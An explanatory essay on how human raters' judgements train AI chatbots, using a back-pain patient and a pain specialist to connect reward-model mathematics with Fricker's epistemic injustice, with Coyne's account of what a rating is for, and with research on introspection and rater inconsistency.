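# Whose testimony counts when AI systems learn preferences from people

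## How people's judgements train AI systems, and what it means to be disbelieved

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on people's judgements. People read pairs of answers and say which is better, and training adjusts the chatbot until it tends to give the kind of answer they chose. Preference learning means training a system on people's choices between outputs, or on the scores they give them. A rater is anyone whose comparisons, scores or clicks are used in this training, whether a paid worker, an expert or an ordinary user.

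Raters disagree about which chatbot answers are better. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get through a working day when back pain flares up. Answer A suggests working in short stretches, lying down before the pain peaks, and no longer seeing a day of rest as a failure. Answer B sets out a programme of gradually increasing exercise and recommends a medication review. A woman who has had chronic back pain for eleven years picks A, and a pain specialist picks B. Her choice rests on a first-person report, which is a statement about her own experience. On a bad day, she could follow A but could not even start on B. The specialist's choice rests on a third-party judgement, which is an assessment of someone else's interests. The specialist expects patients like her to be better off in a year if they keep moving. Both may be right, but the training process still has to count their ratings equally,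 give one more weight, or discard one.

### From a choice to a trained model

The standard method for training AI systems on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. Raters rank a chatbot's answers by some criterion, such as which is less harmful. Where several raters judged the same answer, the developers combine their verdicts, for instance by majority rule. They use the results to build a second model, called a reward model, that can score any possible answer. Then they adjust the chatbot by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by that score, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The method is attractive because most people can recognise a good answer much more easily than they can write a rule for one.

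The reward model needs some rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B. On the right, $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers, which can be negative. The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is the constant 2.718… This function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. If the two scores are equal, raters are predicted to pick each answer half the time, since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. If A is one point ahead, the formula predicts that raters pick it about 73% of the time, and if it is three points ahead, about 95%.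 Because the formula uses only the difference between the scores, a single score has no meaning by itself, and adding 100 to both leaves every prediction unchanged.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. Each comparison adds a penalty (the "loss") of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$, which is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one and large when it scores far below. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty.

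The formula has a symbol for each answer but none for the person judging. The assumption behind this is clearer in the formal account of the method in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), where the feedback comes from a human whose desires fit one reward function, plus some random noise. Casper and colleagues note that reality departs from this in several ways. Under this single-person assumption, disagreement between the patient and the specialist is treated as inconsistency in one person's judgements.

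What the reward model learns from them depends on each rater's credibility weight, meaning how strongly one person's report moves what the system learns. Call the patient's weight $w_p$ and the specialist's $w_s$, multiply each person's penalty by their weight, and write $d$ for the gap $r(A) - r(B)$. For this one pair the total penalty is

$$-w_p \log \sigma(d) - w_s \log \sigma(-d)$$

A little calculus shows that it is lowest where $\sigma(d) = w_p/(w_p + w_s)$, which is the same as $d = \log(w_p/w_s)$. (A real reward model fits a great many comparisons at once with shared parameters, so the arithmetic is never this clean.)

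With equal weights, the reward model gives A and B the same score, although neither rater thought they were equally good. If the specialist's rating counts three times as much as the patient's, B scores higher by $\log 3$, about 1.1 points. If the developers drop the patient's rating, no remaining rating favours A, and the gap widens until something else in the training stops it. Unequal numbers of raters can have a similar effect without anyone setting a weight. If nine specialists prefer B and one patient prefers A, and each rating counts once, B scores higher by $\log 9$, about 2.2 points.

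The reinforcement learning step can then magnify the gap. Developers normally reward the chatbot for high scores and penalise it for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the ideal solution to this trade-off multiplies the original probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the case where the specialist counts three times as much, the odds of the chatbot giving B rather than A go up by a factor of $3^{1/\beta}$, which is 3 when $\beta$ is 1, 9 when it is 0.5, and about 59,000 when it is 0.1. Actual training may stop well short of the ideal solution, but a fairly modest difference in weight at the rating stage can still mean that users almost never see one of the answers.

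Because this solution ties every score to the chatbot's own probabilities, developers can rewrite the Bradley–Terry formula in terms of those probabilities and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced this popular shortcut, which removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning but still uses the raters' choices, and whatever weights they carry, as before.

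AI systems now also replace many human raters, largely because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI one less than a cent. The AI rater typically works from written principles or a checklist of numerically weighted items, so whoever writes these has much of the say over what counts. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says, human ratings are noisy but not very biased, while AI ratings are consistent but more biased. An AI rater that undervalues what the patient liked about answer A would presumably do so every time.

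### Who sets the weight

Developers usually decide how far to believe patients indirectly, through smaller decisions that can each change how much one person's view affects the final model. Coyne lists the main ones: whom to recruit, how to word the instructions, how to check that ratings are valid, and how to combine ratings when raters differ.

Dropping raters who contradict themselves can change what is judged harmful. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out the most inconsistent raters in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They have a serious reason for wanting such checks, since people often give an answer without holding any real opinion, and it makes little sense to average opinions that don't exist. But keeping the inconsistent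 raters is also a decision, with fairly large effects judging by these figures.

Combining raters' judgements always involves weighting their credibility, and no weighting is neutral. Counting everyone equally is also a weighting, and in the back-pain case it produces a verdict that neither rater holds. The question is therefore who sets the weights and on what grounds.

*From Efficiency to Equity* (2024), a study of fairness in preference learning, warns that models may capture some users' preferences significantly less well than others'. It treats this as a problem of epistemic injustice, a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker.

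### Testimony and prejudice

Philosophers use the word testimony for anything people tell one another, in court or out of it. A great deal of what anyone knows comes this way. People know their own date of birth, for example, only because somebody told them. (Whether a rater who clicks on answer A is telling anybody anything is itself open to dispute.)

David Hume and Thomas Reid disagreed about what a hearer needs before believing a speaker. Hume thought trust has to rest on experience, and that people believe reports because they have found that similar reports usually match the facts. Reid thought hearers should start by trusting and stop only if they have a reason for doubt. A developer who weights every rater equally is acting a bit like Reid, and one who weights raters by their track record is acting a bit like Hume.

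In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) argues that a hearer should give a speaker as much credibility as the evidence of the speaker's truthfulness supports. A speaker who gets less has a credibility deficit, and one who gets more has a credibility excess.

For Fricker, a credibility deficit is a testimonial injustice only when prejudice causes it. In the central case this is identity prejudice, which is prejudice against people because of a social identity such as their race, gender or class. To illustrate a deficit without injustice, Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a new acquaintance online, finds him listed under medical sciences, and takes him for a medic. When he offers a firm opinion on a technical debate in ethics, she discounts it. In fact he is an ethicist who works in a medical department. She has underrated him, but Fricker says this honest mistake would not wrong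 him even if her search had been hopelessly careless.

Fricker's example comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, Dickie. Her evidence is that Ripley has Dickie's rings, which Dickie had told her he would never take off, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*. Dickie's father, Herbert Greenleaf, dismisses her by saying, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." On Fricker's reading, Greenleaf may mean well and may not realise that he is using Marge's sex to silence her. This sort of prejudice affects how a hearer perceives a speaker, and it can do so even when the hearer would sincerely reject the stereotype.

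In that exchange, Greenleaf misses the truth about his own son, which is a loss to him, but he also wrongs Marge. Fricker describes this as a wrong to her "in her capacity as a knower". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, being able to reason and to pass on what one knows is central to being a person, so denying out of prejudice that Marge can do these things wrongs her even if nothing else follows. Such disbelief often does further harm. A court may convict an innocent defendant, an employer may pass over a good candidate, and people who are often disbelieved can lose confidence in their own judgement.

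Fricker doesn't treat credibility excess the same way. Her example is an overworked family doctor whose patients ask questions that only a specialist could answer properly. Their excessive trust is a burden, but it doesn't insult the doctor as a knower. She allows one exception, for a person whom a lifetime of undeserved deference has made arrogant and closed-minded. She also denies that credibility is a good like money, which people have to share out fairly, because it isn't generally in short supply, and a hearer can believe one speaker more without believing another less.

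That holds for most conversations. It does not hold for a reward model whose raters disagree. In the back-pain calculation only the ratio $w_p/w_s$ affected the result, so doubling both weights changes nothing, and doubling the specialist's alone has exactly the effect of halving the patient's. One rater's excess is another's deficit. (Whether a deficit that comes out of a formula can be an injustice in Fricker's sense, when there may be no prejudiced hearer anywhere in the process, is a harder question.)

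The opening case features a pain patient because Fricker and Law discuss one in *Think Interview*. Their patient reports increased pain, and the staff doubt her. If they doubt her because of some personal eccentricity, Fricker calls the injustice incidental. If they doubt a black woman's chronic pain because of how they see black women, it is systematic, because the same prejudice affects her in other parts of her life. Fricker also describes a "pre-emptive" form, in which prejudice means that nobody asks the person at all.

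Kidd and Carel (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, argue that chronically ill people are especially likely to be unfairly disbelieved. They point to stereotypes of the patient as a "moaner", or as too anxious to think straight. They don't claim that patients are always reliable, and they accept that many patients understand some aspects of their illness less well than their doctors do. But they object to treating patients as less credible about everything for that reason. Their objection seems right in the back-pain case, where the specialist probably deserves more credibility on what exercise does over a year, and the patient on what she can manage when the pain is bad. A rating form that asks only which answer is better combines these two questions, so a single weight has to cover both.

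### When the words are missing

Fricker's other kind of epistemic injustice, hermeneutical injustice, arises before anyone judges the speaker's credibility. It happens when people cannot make sense of an important experience, or explain it to others, because the shared concepts they need are missing, and those concepts are missing because their group has had too little part in shaping them. For example, before there was a term for sexual harassment, women who experienced it at work struggled to understand what was happening to them and to complain about it. Post-partum depression has a similar history.

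The gap can be partial, as when a person understands her experience well and shares words for it with others in her position, but the people she has to convince lack those words. Kidd and Carel think this is the usual situation of ill people. Most can describe what their illness is like, but their descriptions play little or no role in clinical decisions.

Preference learning can easily reproduce the problem. The reward model receives the patient's choice as a single label, A over B. The form may also ask her to score accuracy, helpfulness and safety. But she valued that the answer didn't treat lying down as giving in, and none of those categories quite fits that. A higher credibility weight would make her choice count for more, but the form would still have no category for her reason.

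## What a rating counts as: instruction, evidence or authority

A company that asks the back-pain patient to choose between A and B might want her to apply its own policy on health advice, to tell it something it doesn't know, or to settle the matter. The weight her choice deserves depends on which of these jobs she has. Coyne argues that developers rarely make this clear, and names the three jobs extension, evidence and authority. (Coyne calls them models, but they are accounts of what a rating is for, not pieces of software.)

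### Three jobs for a rater

When ratings are used to extend the designers' judgment, raters stand in for designers who have no time to judge thousands of answers themselves, and they try to guess what the designers would say. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 work this way when they wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". On this view, designers have no reason to defer to a rater when they think she got a case wrong.

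Suppose the company's policy is to follow clinical guidelines, and the guidelines favour exercise. The patient should then pick B, whatever she thinks of it, and if she picks A the company can correct the label. Her eleven years of pain don't qualify her for this job, and may even be a drawback if they make it harder for her to answer as the designers would.

When a rating counts as evidence, it gives the designers a reason to change their minds, and they would be irrational to ignore it. It can be evidence about a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether its members find an expression offensive.

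The back-pain case has questions of both kinds. The specialist's knowledge of exercise and the patient's knowledge of her bad days are both evidence about facts. But the company might want to know what people with chronic back pain would rather hear. For that it needs many patients, and the specialist is useful only as someone who may be good at guessing their views. If 70 of 100 patients choose A and 30 choose B, the finding is that split, not just that A won. A reward model fitted to all 100 choices would put A ahead by $\log(70/30)$, about 0.85 points. Fitting it only to the majority verdict would have the same effect as dropping the 30 ratings for B, and would make A's lead far larger.

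When raters have authority, their decisions give designers a reason to act even if the designers think them mistaken. Evidence only gives designers a reason to believe something, and they then work out what to do about it. Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has this authority. A group can acquire it, as a sort of "mini-legislature", if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers have agreed, at least tacitly, to let them decide. Coyne argues that raters can be independent even of the people who write their questions, since governments often set up independent agencies and then keep their distance, and designers could do the same.

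A panel like this might decide whether a chatbot should bring up treatment when the user only asked how to get through a working day. Reasonable people disagree about that, and no fact seems to settle it. If the patient and the specialist were drawn for the panel, each would have one vote, regardless of medical training or years of pain. A panel that mirrored the whole population would also contain few people with severe chronic pain. Coyne mentions the view that small groups should have some influence beyond their numbers, but that view doesn't specify how much.

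Treating a rating as instruction, evidence or authority has quite different practical consequences. In the table, which follows Coyne's analysis, a gold-standard label is an answer that designers or experts decide in advance is correct and use to grade raters.

| The rating's job | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | How to check answers | May designers overrule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which answer best fits company policy?" | Gold-standard labels; agreement between raters | Yes, freely |
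| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Agreement between raters | Only on the strength of other evidence |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of what the community thinks | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither gold-standard labels nor agreement | Only with better evidence about the community |
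| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither gold-standard labels nor agreement | Not merely because they disagree |

Agreement between raters is reassuring when the question has one right answer. When the aim is to learn how views vary, or to let people decide, disagreement isn't a sign that anyone rated badly.

### Mixtures and failures

Some of these roles are incompatible. Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension flatly inconsistent. If designers choose raters because they agree with them, train those raters on worked examples and override them when they stray, the designers have removed the independence that authority requires.

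Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because matching what the designers think is a different goal from finding out what is true. The exception is a company whose own preference is for the chatbot to get the facts right. It should recruit people who know the facts rather than people who think like its staff. For example, if its only policy on back pain is to recommend whatever helps, it has a reason to listen to the patient.

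Of the three ways to treat a rating, evidence and authority combine best. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, who points out that people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. Even so, a rater may feel torn between seeking the truth and representing other people.

When an AI rater applies the designers' written principles, its ratings combine the designers' judgement with its own reading of words like "harmful", which it learned from a vast body of text. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group of people chooses the principles, so the rater extends that group's judgement instead of the designers'.

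Coyne describes three ways a rating process can go wrong when its designers lose track of what the ratings are for. One is self-defeat, where parts of the process work against each other. A company might want to learn community standards but drop raters who disagree with its designers. In the back-pain case, it might recruit patients for their experience and then grade them against the specialist's answers. Coyne finds minor cases of self-defeat in OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2022 work.

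Unclear instructions produce what Coyne calls fragmentation, where some raters guess at company policy, others report their own views, and all the ratings are pooled. OpenAI told its raters to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whose idea of harmless they should use. The words are also ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. The patient who picked A was presumably thinking of what she could act on. Checks for inconsistency won't catch these differences, because each rater may be consistent.

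An experiment on hate speech suggests that better wording alone does little to help. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts. (NLP is natural language processing, the use of computers to process human language.) They asked one group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" They asked another whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and gave them detailed guidelines. A control group got the question about criteria with only a short definition.

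Röttger and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.20 in the "personally" group, 0.78 in the group with full guidelines and 0.15 in the control group. The "personally" group agreed 74% of the time, but most posts got the same label, and the kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%. The control group also tended to disagree over the same posts as the "personally" group. So people whom the researchers asked to apply a standard seem to have used their own unless they also got pages of instructions. Agreement is only indirect evidence of what raters think their job is, but the sample questions in the table probably need a lot of explanation to work.

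Coyne finds misattribution the most troubling failure. It happens when a company's public account of its raters doesn't match what it did with their ratings. For example, a company could announce that patients had shaped its health advice when it had overruled them whenever they departed from policy. The patients would then appear to share the blame for bad advice, although the designers had kept control. Open extension at least makes clear who is responsible.

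Outsiders may struggle to spot misattribution from published papers. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract the details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 research papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers frequently reported how raters were recruited and what expertise they had, but often left out how they were trained, how far they agreed and how disagreements were resolved. Readers would need those missing details to work out whether the raters were free to differ from the designers.

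### Separate questions, separate pipelines

Coyne mainly recommends that developers stop collecting one overall verdict and instead split what they want from a chatbot into separate qualities. For each quality, they should choose the right job for raters and build a pipeline with its own raters, instructions and checks. The choice of job depends mainly on what would make an answer right. Questions about medication doses call for evidence about facts, while judging whether it is offensive to reproduce a popular song's lyrics calls for evidence about community views. Tone can be left to extension, since the chatbot is the company's product and nobody else has much claim to decide how chatty it is.

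Ratings on politically controversial questions count as authority. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but the panel would be deciding a separate question, whether the chatbot should answer.

For back pain, the company could ask specialists whether the claims about exercise and medication are correct, and ask patients whether they could follow the advice on a bad day. This would answer each question separately, but it would take more computing and effort.

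Separate pipelines don't remove the need for weights. Suppose the patients' pipeline puts A two points ahead for being manageable, and the specialists' pipeline puts B two points ahead for long-term benefit. The chatbot still has to give one answer. If the developers add the scores with weights $w_m$ for manageability and $w_b$ for benefit, A's overall lead is

$$2w_m - 2w_b$$

A wins if manageability has the larger weight, and B wins if benefit does. The scores are little help in choosing the weights. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-point lead means that about 88% of raters chose that answer, so it measures how widely they agreed, not how much the difference matters to anyone's life.

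Coyne accepts that the problem is unsolved, though a single pipeline has the same problem. Coyne suggests treating the conflict as another question for the same framework, so that designers, evidence or a representative panel might settle it. That seems right but incomplete, because someone still has to choose among those three, and for now the designers do.

### Whether a click is testimony

The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished between an informant, who tells you something, and a source of information, which you read like a thermometer. People can be either. In *Group Testimony?*, Fricker imagines a friend who comes home from a match with a sunburned nose. She can learn from his nose that the afternoon was sunny, but he hasn't told her so. Even if she overhears him telling someone else that he forgot his sun cream, he is still only a source of information for her, because he wasn't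 speaking to her.

For Fricker, telling adds a kind of trust. She takes an example from the philosopher Annette Baier, in which Immanuel Kant's neighbours use his regular habits as a clock. If Kant sleeps in, they might be late, but they can't complain that he let them down. A neighbour who asks him the time can complain if he lies, because by answering her he accepted responsibility for what she would believe. Fricker also says that telling succeeds only if the hearer recognises that the speaker is trying to tell her something.

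There is a good case that a rater's click is more like Kant's walk than like his answer. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show how a robot could learn what people want from almost anything they do, by treating each action as a choice from a set of options. In its simplest form, their rule for the probability that a person picks option $c$ is

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{k\,r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{k\,r(c')}}$$

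Here $r(c)$ is how good the option is by the person's own standards, $k$ is how reliably she picks better options over worse ones, and the sum runs over everything she could have chosen. With two answers and $k = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The same rule also covers a person who switches a robot off instead of letting it continue and, with some additions, shoes lined up neatly by a door, since somebody must have arranged them deliberately. Jeon and colleagues describe some information as "purposefully communicated" and some as leaked. Their mathematics treats both the same way, so what the system learns doesn't depend on whether the patient meant to communicate anything.

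A rater who clicks on A also doesn't state any particular proposition. She may have chosen A because she thought it more accurate, because she could manage it, or because it was shorter and she wanted to finish. On Fricker's account, telling requires the audience to recognise the speaker's intention to tell it something, and a training algorithm that lowers a penalty doesn't do that.

The reply is that the company asked the patient a question and she answered it. A nod isn't a sentence either, but someone who nods when you ask whether the train has left has told you that it has. The question supplies the content. If the question is vague then so is the answer, but that is a reason to ask a better question. As for recognition, the people who wrote the question know what a click on A is supposed to convey, and Fricker allows that a speaker can address a broad audience, even "anyone who wants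 to know". It also matters how the company would react if it found that a rater had been clicking at random. It would feel cheated, which nobody feels about a broken thermometer. (That might only be because it had paid for the work.)

The reply seems right about ratings that people give in answer to a question. Jeon and colleagues show how a system can use a person's choice, which leaves open what the person was doing when she made it. On Fricker's account, a hearer can step back from what someone tells her and weigh it as evidence, as she might with a known gossip, and he has still told her. But the reply doesn't cover everything that companies can learn from users, because someone who copies a chatbot's answer or closes the window in annoyance hasn't told anyone anything.

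The meaning of a rating also depends on the rater's role. If the patient's rating counts as evidence about facts, she is telling the company something about back pain, which it can believe or not. If it counts as extension, she is telling the company only what she thinks its designers would want. If it counts as authority, she is voting. A vote isn't true or false, so a company that ignores hers overrides her but doesn't necessarily disbelieve her.

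Even when a rating is testimony, developers don't automatically wrong the rater by treating it as data. Crawford (2021) explains in *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition* that Fricker objects to using people as sources of information only when it denies their standing as knowers. Crawford doubts that even Greenleaf's dismissal of Marge clearly does this. Asking someone a question doesn't guarantee respect for her as an informant, either. In *Prediscursive Epistemic Injury*, Lobb discusses a doctor who consults his patient as a formality, then doubts her as soon as she contradicts his paperwork. A company that asks patients for their views but keeps only the ratings that match its gold-standard labels does much the same.

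### Reports that fit none of the three

The most important thing the patient knows is that she could not even start on B on a bad day. Her first-person report of this doesn't fit neatly into any of Coyne's three jobs.

Her rating doesn't extend the designers' views, because they have none about her bad days. It also doesn't have authority in Coyne's sense, which comes from representing other people. She has a special say over how she lives with her own pain, but that say doesn't come from being picked in a lottery, and it doesn't entitle her to decide what a chatbot tells everyone else.

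Evidence comes closest. Coyne counts first-hand knowledge as a qualification, and notes that often only people in the right position can foresee how a decision will harm them. That is a good reason to recruit the patient, but her report is hard to check. The usual check for facts is whether raters agree, but another patient who manages B perfectly well hasn't shown that she is wrong about herself. No designer or specialist can write a gold-standard label for what she can do at her worst. If the company treats her report as evidence about a community, it becomes one entry in a tally of pain patients. That tally may be what the company needs for a general policy, but she was answering a different question.

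She could still be mistaken, perhaps because she has never tried a programme like B or because a recent bad week is affecting her memory. The company could ask her again in a month, or ask her to try B and keep a diary. Either would test her report against her own experience rather than against other raters' answers.

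## How well people know their own preferences and experiences

Whether a company should take the back-pain patient's word depends partly on what she is claiming. She might be describing how she feels now ("this hurts"), stating a preference ("I want this one"), making a prediction ("this will help me") or asserting a fact about the world ("this is correct"). Her click on answer A could express any or all of these.

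One reason to defer to people about themselves is that they may know the facts better. Another is that they may have the right to decide. A friend may know better than you do that you'll regret a third drink, but it is still up to you whether to have one.

The claim that people have better access to their own minds than others do is strongest for what they are feeling now. The patient feels her pain, while everyone else has to infer it from what she says and does. She can hardly be wrong that it hurts, since a pain that only seems to hurt still hurts. But rating it six out of ten relies on a scale, and calling it worse than last month relies on her memory, as does her report that she couldn't even start on B on a bad day. Her right to decide is irrelevant here, because nobody decides whether her back hurts.

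There are two reasons to defer to what a person says about her own preferences. She knows things about what she wants that she has never told anyone, and if she is choosing for herself, wanting something is normally reason enough to let her have it, even if she can't explain why. But wanting something involves what she would choose on other occasions as well as what she feels, and she may not know what she would choose. Her right to choose also covers only her own life.

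A patient's introspection is less reliable for predictions than for her current preferences and experiences. She knows what treatments she has already tried and what she is likely to keep up, but her specialist knows how similar patients got on, and neither can tell by introspection how she will be doing next year. She has the right to try a treatment, but that doesn't make it more likely to work.

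Neither reason applies to facts beyond a person's own preferences and experiences. Whether lying down slows recovery doesn't depend on who is asking, so a person's opinion about it should be weighted by how much she knows. She can also know that she likes an answer, perhaps because it flatters her, and wrongly believe it is correct.

### Explaining choices they never made

The best-known evidence against first-person authority concerns preferences, especially people's reasons for them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one of their experiments, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice.

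Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people would notice if someone switched their choice. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Three times per person, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

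People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% even counting those they reported afterwards. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made with about as much confidence and detail as they gave for their real choices. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected, while others described the face they had picked, such as by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph in front of them. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

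Choice blindness also occurs with taste and smell. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, switched jams and teas, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even with cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they detected no more than half. People failed to compare what they were tasting with what they had tasted a moment earlier, which is again a matter of memory, so the result doesn't mean they were wrong about what they were tasting.

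Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their choices are switched, using the kind of ratings that train chatbots. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. On the page after four of these comparisons, Wu presented the rejected answer as the worker's choice and asked why it was better. Workers objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. But 34.5% of the explanations matched the answer the worker had really chosen, compared with 21% that matched the substitute. Most of the others were too vague to match either. Many workers therefore remembered something of their choice without saying that anything was wrong.

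Wu's experiment is a better reason to distrust workers' written explanations than their choices. Wu treats undetected swaps as a sign that training data are unreliable, but the swaps came after the ratings, so all 200 original choices could have been sound. Ordinary rating platforms also don't switch people's choices, and they often keep both answers on screen, whereas Wu's page showed only one.

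### Noticing without saying so

People sometimes notice a swap but don't report it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues showed 41 people pairs of photographs on a computer and made eight swaps per person. People reported 56.4% of the swaps immediately. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which pairs it had affected, people identified most of the rest, bringing the total to 92.1%. They rarely picked pairs that the researchers had left alone, so they weren't guessing. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned. Many said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

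*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a replication in Singapore, supports the same conclusion. The 32 participants pointed out only 16.9% of swaps immediately, but three-quarters of the participants reported a problem either then or when the researchers asked afterwards.

Silence probably doesn't fully explain the low detection rate, because Johansson and colleagues also questioned people afterwards and still got a low figure. In a thesis at Lund University, Vogel found that people miss false feedback even when researchers tell them to look for it. How much people notice seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Grassi and colleagues used no sleight of hand and gave people five seconds to look at the false photograph before they had to speak.

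The way researchers ask also matters. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 students. For one of each student's three swapped choices, an interviewer first spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student relive the choice. The interviewer asked how the student had chosen, including what they looked at first and what happened next, but never why. Students detected 80% of swaps after such an interview and 33% without one. The interviewer knew which photographs were false, which could have influenced the students, and few companies would pay for a half-hour interview about one rating. Still, asking people to write down their reasons in a box may be a poor way to find out what they know about their choices.

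More direct evidence suggests that people know quite a lot about what drives their choices. In a study by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with each option described by nine features. They then said how much each feature had mattered, and the researchers compared their answers with weights estimated from their choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be a perfect match.

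People might have worked this out by watching themselves choose, as an outsider could. To check, Morris and colleagues showed other people all of someone's choices and paid them for accuracy. These observers did worse than the person who had made the choices. About half the people in the home studies had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. The task was easier than rating chatbot answers in one way, because the features were on the screen, while the patient has no list that includes "doesn't treat rest as failure".

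### Asking the same person twice

If a rater really prefers one answer, she should usually give the same verdict when asked again. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when people were asked the same question months apart, many of their answers on several political issues looked almost random. An answer with no opinion behind it is called a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and results can change a great deal when a survey offers "I don't know".

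A person with a constructed preference cares about the matter but forms a judgement only when asked, so the answer depends on what comes to mind. For example, people respond differently to a treatment when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets to test whether people rate similar items consistently. In PRISM, people scored how much they liked chatbot answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers paired similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

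These rates probably overstate the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM. Nearly all had the same question, but only 65 had the same answer, and raters ought to score different answers differently. PluriHarms supplied just seven pairs of requests, and in four of them one request was meant to be worse than the other. In more than 100 of the 240 "inconsistencies" from PluriHarms, a rater scored the worse request clearly higher, as Ghafouri and colleagues thought a careful rater should.

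Cleaner evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where the same person rated identical exchanges with the same chatbot at least 15 points apart. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four others to confusion or careless reading and one to a real but unsettled view. In one case classified as a constructed preference, a person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

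The researchers sorted these cases by hand, and partly by topic. They classified all 18 greetings, thank-yous and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, more or less because they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about them. Because they looked only at inconsistent ratings, the 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

PluriHarms also had three pairs of requests that differed only in wording. Raters' two scores were within 15 points 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. The share of large gaps is worrying, but three pairs is a very small sample, and a single researcher judged which requests were equivalent.

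### What filtering removes

The finding that filtering flips the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts rests on a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of her scores within a theme}}{\text{average variance of her scores in random sets of the same size}}$$

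This doesn't really measure whether people contradict themselves, because a rater who thinks some privacy requests are harmless and others appalling will get a high value even though she may be right.

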